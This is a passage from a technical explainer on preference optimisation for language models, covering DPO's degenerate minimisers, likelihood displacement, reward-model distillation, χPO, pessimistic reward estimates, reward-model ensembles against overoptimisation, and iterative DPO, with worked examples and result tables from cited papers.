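where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z, so every policy has an implicit reward. Z is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels when we subtract one reward from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

DPO loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ] − β ln[ π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) ] )

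where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The new policy's probabilities for all other answers don't appear in the formula. The table shows what this allows for a single comparison with β = 0.1.

| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Favours the preferred answer | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
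| Favours untried answers | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.34 |

The last policy has by far the lowest loss, although it makes the preferred answer a tenth as likely and puts 99% of the probability on answers nobody compared. The loss depends only on how much the ratio between the probabilities of the two logged answers has grown. That ratio grew by a factor of 12 in the second row and 10,000 in the third.

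The KL penalty in the original objective doesn't prevent this, because DPO treats each policy as the best one for its own implicit reward. Without the constant, the last policy's implicit rewards are −0.23 for the preferred answer and −1.15 for the rejected one. If the untried answers all gain in proportion, each has an implicit reward of +0.02. The logged comparison is consistent with all three values.

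### The degenerate minimisers of DPO

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no answer appears in more than one comparison and that the policy has a separate parameter for every answer. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of all rejected answers goes to 0 and every preferred answer keeps some probability above 0, however small. The value of β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies minimise the loss.

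The assumptions are more realistic than they look. Fisch and colleagues point out that most datasets have one or a few labels per pair of answers, while the policy may have billions of parameters. When a pair has a single label, the preferred answer wins 100% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model can match that rate only with an infinite difference in reward.

Collecting more labels per pair would solve part of the problem. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, the loss is lowest at a finite ratio between the two answers' probabilities. With β = 0.1, that ratio has to grow by a factor of 4^10, about a million. But the labels still don't determine how much probability the two answers should have together.

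*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the two methods. Every policy that PPO can find with a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO can't find. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. After one comparison between the first two, DPO may give the three answers probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9. PPO can't find this policy because its KL penalty also covers the new answers the model writes, and that penalty is infinite for an answer the reference policy never gives.

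Like IPS, DPO lacks feedback on outputs that were not logged. Both objectives are computed from the policy's probabilities for logged outputs, and neither determines where the remaining probability goes. DPO's degenerate minimisers are most similar to the one Lawrence and colleagues found for self-normalised estimates, where a policy needs only a tiny probability on a well-rated output and zero on the worse ones.

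Unlike IPS, DPO doesn't divide by propensities, so a rare answer doesn't get an enormous weight. Its loss can't fall below 0, whereas an IPS estimate can fall far below the lowest possible risk. The logarithm in the loss also heavily penalises giving the preferred answer zero probability, and making a rejected answer more likely never lowers the loss. A policy that avoids every logged answer therefore doesn't minimise the loss, but one that avoids nearly all of them can.

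### Whether training reaches these policies

A bad policy with a low loss matters only if training reaches it. If the policy has a separate score for each answer, a small gradient step on the DPO loss raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's score by the same amount and leaves the other scores unchanged. Starting from the reference policy in the table, training reaches a loss of 0.34 with the preferred answer's probability at about 93%, rather than the bad policy's 1%.

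Language models share parameters between answers, and this can change the outcome. Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple model that draws each word independently. If its vocabulary has ten equally likely words and it is trained on a comparison in which "very good" beats "very bad", training raises the weight of "good" and lowers the weight of "bad". The weight of "very" doesn't change because the word occurs in both answers. The probability of "very good" first rises from 1% to about 3%, then falls to 0.1% by the time the weight of "good" has grown a thousandfold. At that point the model writes "good good" 98% of the time.

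Researchers call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". In the word model, it is worst when the two answers are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that several studies of real language models also attribute it to similar pairs. The paper also cites findings that DPO tends to harm performance on maths and reasoning. Few answers to a maths problem are correct, so when a correct answer loses probability, a wrong one is likely to gain it.

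Recent work still finds this problem. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) trained Pythia-410M on human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that the preferred and rejected answers could both become less likely while the gap between them widened. The probability moved to outputs the model was already confident in. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with others, each defined by a function f of the ratio π/π_ref. It proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if f has its minimum at a ratio of 1 or more. The KL penalty fails this condition because its function, f(t) = t ln t, has its minimum at about 0.37. A new loss that meets the condition reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks, but there is no proof that the condition is sufficient.

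Preventing displacement doesn't always produce a better model. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) tested two altered versions of the DPO loss on Llama-3-8B. One adds a term rewarding imitation of the preferred answers. It had alignment scores of 4.25 and 8.45 on two measures, compared with 9.37 and 16.77 for plain DPO. The other, Cal-DPO, also scored about half as much as plain DPO. Models with 410 million or 8 billion parameters are small by 2026 standards, so these results don't show how much displacement affects the largest commercial systems.

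### Fitting the policy to a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose to fit a reward model first and then train the policy to match it. For each pair, their "distillation" loss is

( r(y_1) − r(y_2) − β ln[ π(y_1) π_ref(y_2) / ( π(y_2) π_ref(y_1) ) ] )²

A fitted reward model gives finite scores, so the policy no longer gains by pushing the ratio towards infinity. But the loss on the logged pairs alone still does not determine the total probability of the two answers. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.92 above the rejected one, the policy in the table that favours untried answers has a distillation loss of 0. The proof that distillation finds the right policy requires pairs that cover all possible answers. Developers can add such pairs without human labels because the reward model can score any answer, though it may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately.

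A second term, γ × KL(π_ref, π), fixes this problem. This penalty grows when the new policy assigns almost no probability to an answer that the reference policy gives. For any γ above 0, among policies with the 10,000-fold ratio in the example, the penalty is lowest when the preferred answer has a probability of about 0.2 and the untried answers keep their original total of 0.8.

In tests on summaries of online posts, the researchers selected sets of 30,000 comparisons in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. A separate reward model, which tended to favour longer summaries, served as the judge. When longer summaries won at most half of the training comparisons, all the distilled methods did better than DPO. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did no better than the distilled methods. On helpfulness comparisons with no deliberate bias, the gain from distillation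 was small. The best distilled policy beat the starting model in 65.8% of cases, compared with 64.2% for DPO.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the KL penalty is too weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely as the reference policy does. Adding a chi-squared penalty, which measures the variance of the importance weights, lowers the limit to roughly 11.

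Their method, χPO, changes one part of the DPO loss. Where DPO has ln t, with t = π/π_ref, χPO has t + ln t. They illustrate the effect with a prompt that has a dependable answer worth 0.5, a common answer worth 0 and two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other 0. Suppose the reference policy gives each rare answer a probability of 0.05%. In about 14% of logs with 1,000 comparisons, neither rare answer appears, and a learner may then take the worthless one for the excellent one. With β = 0.05, the resulting policies are:

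| Policy | Dependable answer | Overrated rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

Both methods misestimate the rewards in the same way, but χPO limits how much this error can change the policy. Both answers in the log have also become less likely under the DPO policy, an effect called displacement. Setting β to 0.1 would largely prevent DPO's failure here, leaving 87% of the probability on the dependable answer. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no value of β works well for DPO in general.

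The paper also proves that χPO, like the earlier pessimistic methods, needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with. As before, the guarantee is of little use for a policy class that can fit every prompt separately. It also requires the Bradley-Terry model to be correct. The paper shows that no method can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

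The χPO loss still depends only on the two logged answers. In the single-comparison example, it is 0.37 for the policy that favours the preferred answer and 0.33 for the degenerate policy that favours untried answers, so the degenerate policy still has the lower loss, as it does under DPO. However, χPO gives a much stronger incentive to raise the preferred answer's probability. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the χPO loss to 0.31, below that of the degenerate policy, but lowers the DPO loss only from 0.58 to 0.56.

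Huang and colleagues tested both methods on summaries with Pythia-1b, using GPT-4o as the judge. The scores are percentages of wins against a baseline, averaged over three runs:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

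With the usual settings in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO does better when training lasts longer or the penalty is weak, so it is more useful as a safeguard against poor settings than as a way to get a better model. With β = 0.05, χPO also got worse by the fourth pass.

### Pessimistic reward estimates

A learner can also be cautious about the rewards themselves. Suppose one answer beat a standard answer in 3 of 4 comparisons and another did so in 150 of 200. Both have the same Bradley-Terry estimate of their lead over the standard answer, ln 3 or about 1.10, but the standard errors are 1.15 and 0.16. A pessimistic learner that subtracts two standard errors from each estimate gets −1.21 for the first answer and 0.77 for the second, so it picks the second.

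Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend this to rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. Their method forms a confidence region around the fitted weights and scores each policy using the weights in that region that are least favourable to it. Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so the method measures uncertainty relative to a reference point. They suggest using the most common features in the data. Without a reference point, an answer could look completely uncertain even after many comparisons.

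Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four answers in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, whatever the number of comparisons n. The pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This is a strong argument for pessimism when coverage is poor, but the method may not be directly usable with neural networks, because nobody has an exact confidence region for them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties for leaving the original policy serve a similar purpose. Huang and colleagues dispute this for the KL penalty, which can be small even when the new policy relies heavily on an answer that the original policy rarely gives.

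### Disagreement between reward models

Optimising against a fitted reward model tends to favour answers whose scores are too high, just as choosing the lowest IPS estimate favours policies whose risk is underestimated. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers starts to fall, which researchers call overoptimisation.

One remedy is to train several reward models and penalise their disagreement. For an answer with scores r_1 to r_k, the learner uses

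average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

If five models score an answer 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, the mean is 3.4 and the variance is 3.84. With λ = 0.5, subtracting λ times the variance from the mean gives 1.48, which is lower than the result for an answer that all five models score at 3.

This resembles CRM's objective, but CRM penalises the variance of weighted losses across log entries, which is zero for a policy that avoids every logged action. The variance across reward models measures uncertainty about the reward of a single answer. The models can score answers that nobody has compared, so the penalty can apply to those answers too, provided the models' scores for them differ.

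In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with five reward models of 44 million parameters each. They used a model with 7 billion parameters to provide labels in place of humans, and in some runs they reversed 25% of those labels. They first used best-of-n sampling, generating up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation, but penalising disagreement between the models or using the lowest score did not.

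With PPO, the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented overoptimisation without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which clearly lowered performance.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also found that averaging several models didn't prevent overoptimisation but penalising their disagreement did. It notes that the penalty may keep a policy away from good unfamiliar answers as well as bad ones. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) identifies the extra memory and computing that large ensembles need as a drawback.

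The more serious weakness is that the models may all be wrong in the same way. If five models all give a worthless answer a score of 5, the variance is 0 and so is the penalty. Coste and colleagues trained their models on the same comparisons and varied only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. The models would presumably share any bias in the labels, including a preference for flattery.

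Fisch and colleagues' results suggest that the members of an ensemble have to differ in a relevant way. The researchers trained five reward models on subsets with different preferences for length, and this ensemble did particularly well when the training comparisons favoured short summaries. An ensemble of snapshots from a single training run brought no gains. The researchers had to know that length was the problem before they could build the successful ensemble.

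### Collecting new answers

All these remedies work with a fixed log. A developer who can collect new comparisons can also sample answers from the trained policy and have someone compare them. If DPO has moved probability to untried answers, this sampling will produce them, and the bad ones will enter the log as rejected answers.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B on a dataset of questions that may invite unsafe answers. In each round of iterative DPO, the current model generated new answers, and the preferences between them came from a learned reward model rather than a person. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a published model.

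| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on the fixed log | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after imitating safe answers from the log | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

New answers improved safety far more than imitation did, though the model was still less helpful than the one in the third row. Selecting better from the old log also helped. Imitating safe answers and dropping comparisons between two unsafe ones made 80.8% of answers safe and raised helpfulness to 2.46. On a general dialogue dataset, iterative DPO raised the score given by an independent reward model from 0.611 to 0.678, and PPO reached 0.718.

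Programming was harder. The next table shows the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved. Test cases decided which programs were correct, so the labels were nearly perfect.

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on the fixed log | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

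After one pass through the CodeContest data, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code and solved none of the problems. This would be expected if training had moved probability to programs outside the log, but Xu and colleagues did not measure whether it had. Iterative DPO, which uses new samples, did slightly better on CodeContest but still did worse than supervised training alone on both benchmarks.

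PPO's advantage also depends on how it is trained. With a small batch size and without the paper's other adjustments, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as the model it started from. The comparison also favours PPO in one respect, because on the programming tasks it received a reward from the test cases for every new program, while DPO trained on the fixed log learned only from the programs in it.
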